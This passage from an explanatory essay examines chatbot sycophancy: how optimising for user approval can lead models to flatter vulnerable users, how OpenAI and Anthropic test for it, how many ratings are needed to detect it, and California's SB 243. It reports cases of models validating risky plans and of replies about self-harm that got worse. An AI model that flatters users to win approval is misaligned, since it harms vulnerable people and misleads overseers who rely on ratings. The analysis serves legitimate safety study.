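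The clinicians' judgements are better evidence because they have relevant training, and they reviewed more than 1,800 replies. But OpenAI had recruited them, and they compared the update with GPT-4o rather than with the version of GPT-5 that the update replaced. They also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, when two people who each labelled a random half of the replies undesirable would agree 50 per cent of the time.

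The estimates for real use are closest to what matters, but they are reductions from a baseline that OpenAI's post doesn't give. If 10 per cent of replies to people with signs of psychosis had been poor, a 65 per cent reduction would leave 3.5 per cent. None of the three measures tracks whether the people in these conversations fared better afterwards.

The changes address the second shared feature by testing conversations that an average would hide. They also address the fifth, because clinicians and written standards provide a judgement independent of users' approval.

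Such safeguards don't have to make a chatbot less popular. OpenAI later tested "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge over time. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. OpenAI said this result came from internal testing, so outsiders can't check it.

### Release tests in 2026

Alongside the October update, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. This partly fills the testing gap that had let HH through. By 2026, its tests included long conversations in which another model played a difficult user and responded to what the chatbot wrote. Such a test can catch a chatbot that is careful at first but later gives in to the user.

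OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant performed about as well as the earlier 5.3 Instant on these tests, and that its declines on emotional reliance were not statistically significant. That doesn't rule out a real decline, because a small test can easily miss one. Small declines in successive models could add up without any single decline being large enough to stop a release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra improved on the older GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI also tested emotional reliance separately for users under 18, and trained Astra not to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships.

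An improved score doesn't show what OpenAI would have done about a bad one. Anthropic's system card for two 2026 models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, is more informative. It reports that tests found some replies to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse. Anthropic says it largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt on its own website, claude.ai. It did not retrain the models to fix them, and other companies that build products on these models may not use the new prompt.

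Anthropic reports that the later Claude Opus 5 had results on user wellbeing comparable to those of Opus 4.8, but that its replies in some conversations about reducing harm were longer and more detailed than they should have been.

These tests also depend on what the company counts as a failure. The blogger thezvi objects in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's mental health tests measure only whether a reply broke the company's policy, not whether it helped or harmed the user. For example, a chatbot could follow the policy by repeating a helpline number to someone who had already called it.

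The training section of the Astra card doesn't mention users' ratings, but OpenAI does use one kind of user feedback as a test. It collects conversations in which users flagged a factual error, gives the same conversations to a new model, and checks whether the error recurs. The user's approval of the new answer doesn't affect the score.

### How many ratings reveal a problem

In the invented example, validating only the vulnerable 2 per cent of users raises their approval from 60 to 95 per cent and the overall average from 60 to 60.7 per cent. To detect the change, a company comparing the old and new versions needs roughly this number of ratings, *n*, for each:

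- *n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new approval rates. With the factor 7.85, the company has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is none. The calculation assumes that every rating comes from a different person and that vulnerable users rate as often as others.

To detect the difference in the overall average, the company needs about 77,000 ratings of each version. With the 39,000 mentioned earlier, it would succeed only about half the time. For the vulnerable group alone, the formula gives 19 ratings, but it is unreliable for such small numbers. A safer figure is 30, which the company could expect to find among 1,500 ratings from all users.

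In practice, the company would have to guess who was vulnerable. If an automated detector flags 90 per cent of vulnerable users and 5 per cent of everyone else, only about 27 per cent of the people it flags are vulnerable, so approval in the flagged group rises from 60 to 69.4 per cent.

| Whose approval the company compares | Approval of old and new versions | Ratings needed for each version |
|---|---|---|
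| All users | 60% and 60.7% | 77,000 |
| Users flagged by the detector | 60% and 69.4% | 6,000, including 400 from flagged users |
| Vulnerable users, perfectly identified | 60% and 95% | 1,500, including 30 from vulnerable users |

Even an imperfect detector cuts the number of ratings needed by more than 90%. But because approval in this group goes up, the company would have to treat a sudden rise as a reason to read the conversations. Reading them is also quicker than collecting ratings. Among 20 flagged conversations about risky plans, about five would involve vulnerable users, and the chatbot would be praising the plan in all five.

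Rarer groups, such as the estimated 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, are much harder to monitor. If approval rose from 60 to 95 per cent in this group alone, the company would need about 63 million ratings of each version to detect the change in the overall average. The detector in the example would help little, because only about one in 80 of the people it flagged would belong to the group. OpenAI compares its own detection problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

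### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an early version of the bill would have barred them from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals and from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The final law does not include that clause.

It would have been difficult to enforce, because almost any improvement can increase usage. It might have covered the appeals to guilt that some companion apps make when users say goodbye. It is less clear whether it would have covered a company that chooses models by how often users return, since the chatbot might never urge anyone to stay.

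The final law focuses on crises and children. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to services such as a hotline, and publish details of how they do this. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to an AI and, during continuing use, remind them "at least every three hours" to take a break. The law firm ZwillGen notes that operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which suggests that keyword searches alone won't be enough.

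A break reminder may interrupt a very long session, but it does nothing about a chatbot that flatters someone for ten minutes a day. It also doesn't reach adults, or children whose age the operator doesn't know.

Operators must also report to the state each year the number of crisis referrals, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims says these reporting duties start on 1 July 2027, so the reports can't yet show whether the law has had any effect.

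Even then, the count will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users were in distress or that the operator had become better at noticing them. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine more than 100 referrals, which would have made its safeguards look active in such a report.

The law also allows people to sue over harms, and such cases may reveal more about training than annual reports do.

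### When users' ratings count for less

If companies give less weight to users' approval, they will have to rely more on their own judgement of what is good for people. A company writes the policy, builds the tests and chooses the graders, and its interests may conflict with those of its users. After several lawsuits, for instance, it might prefer a chatbot that sends every unhappy person to a helpline, even if many only want to talk.

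The history of ChatGPT partly supports this objection. Users recognised HH's flattery after OpenAI's tests had failed to stop it, and many later found GPT-5 cold, which safety scores alone would not have revealed. Professional judgement is also an imperfect substitute, since OpenAI's clinicians disagreed with one another about roughly a quarter of the replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also showed that well-meant written principles can make a model more sycophantic.

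A company can stop rewarding immediate approval without ignoring its users. In the hindsight experiment, the chatbot still learned from the customer's judgement, and only the timing of that judgement changed. Surveys of randomly chosen users and collections of flagged errors also give people a say without teaching a model to please them in the moment.

A company could also treat falls and rises in approval differently. If users liked a new version less, staff would have to find out why before releasing it, but higher approval wouldn't count in its favour. This would let users warn the company about a cold or preachy chatbot without giving a flattering one an advantage. The company would still have to read samples of conversations with vulnerable users, whose ratings barely move the average.
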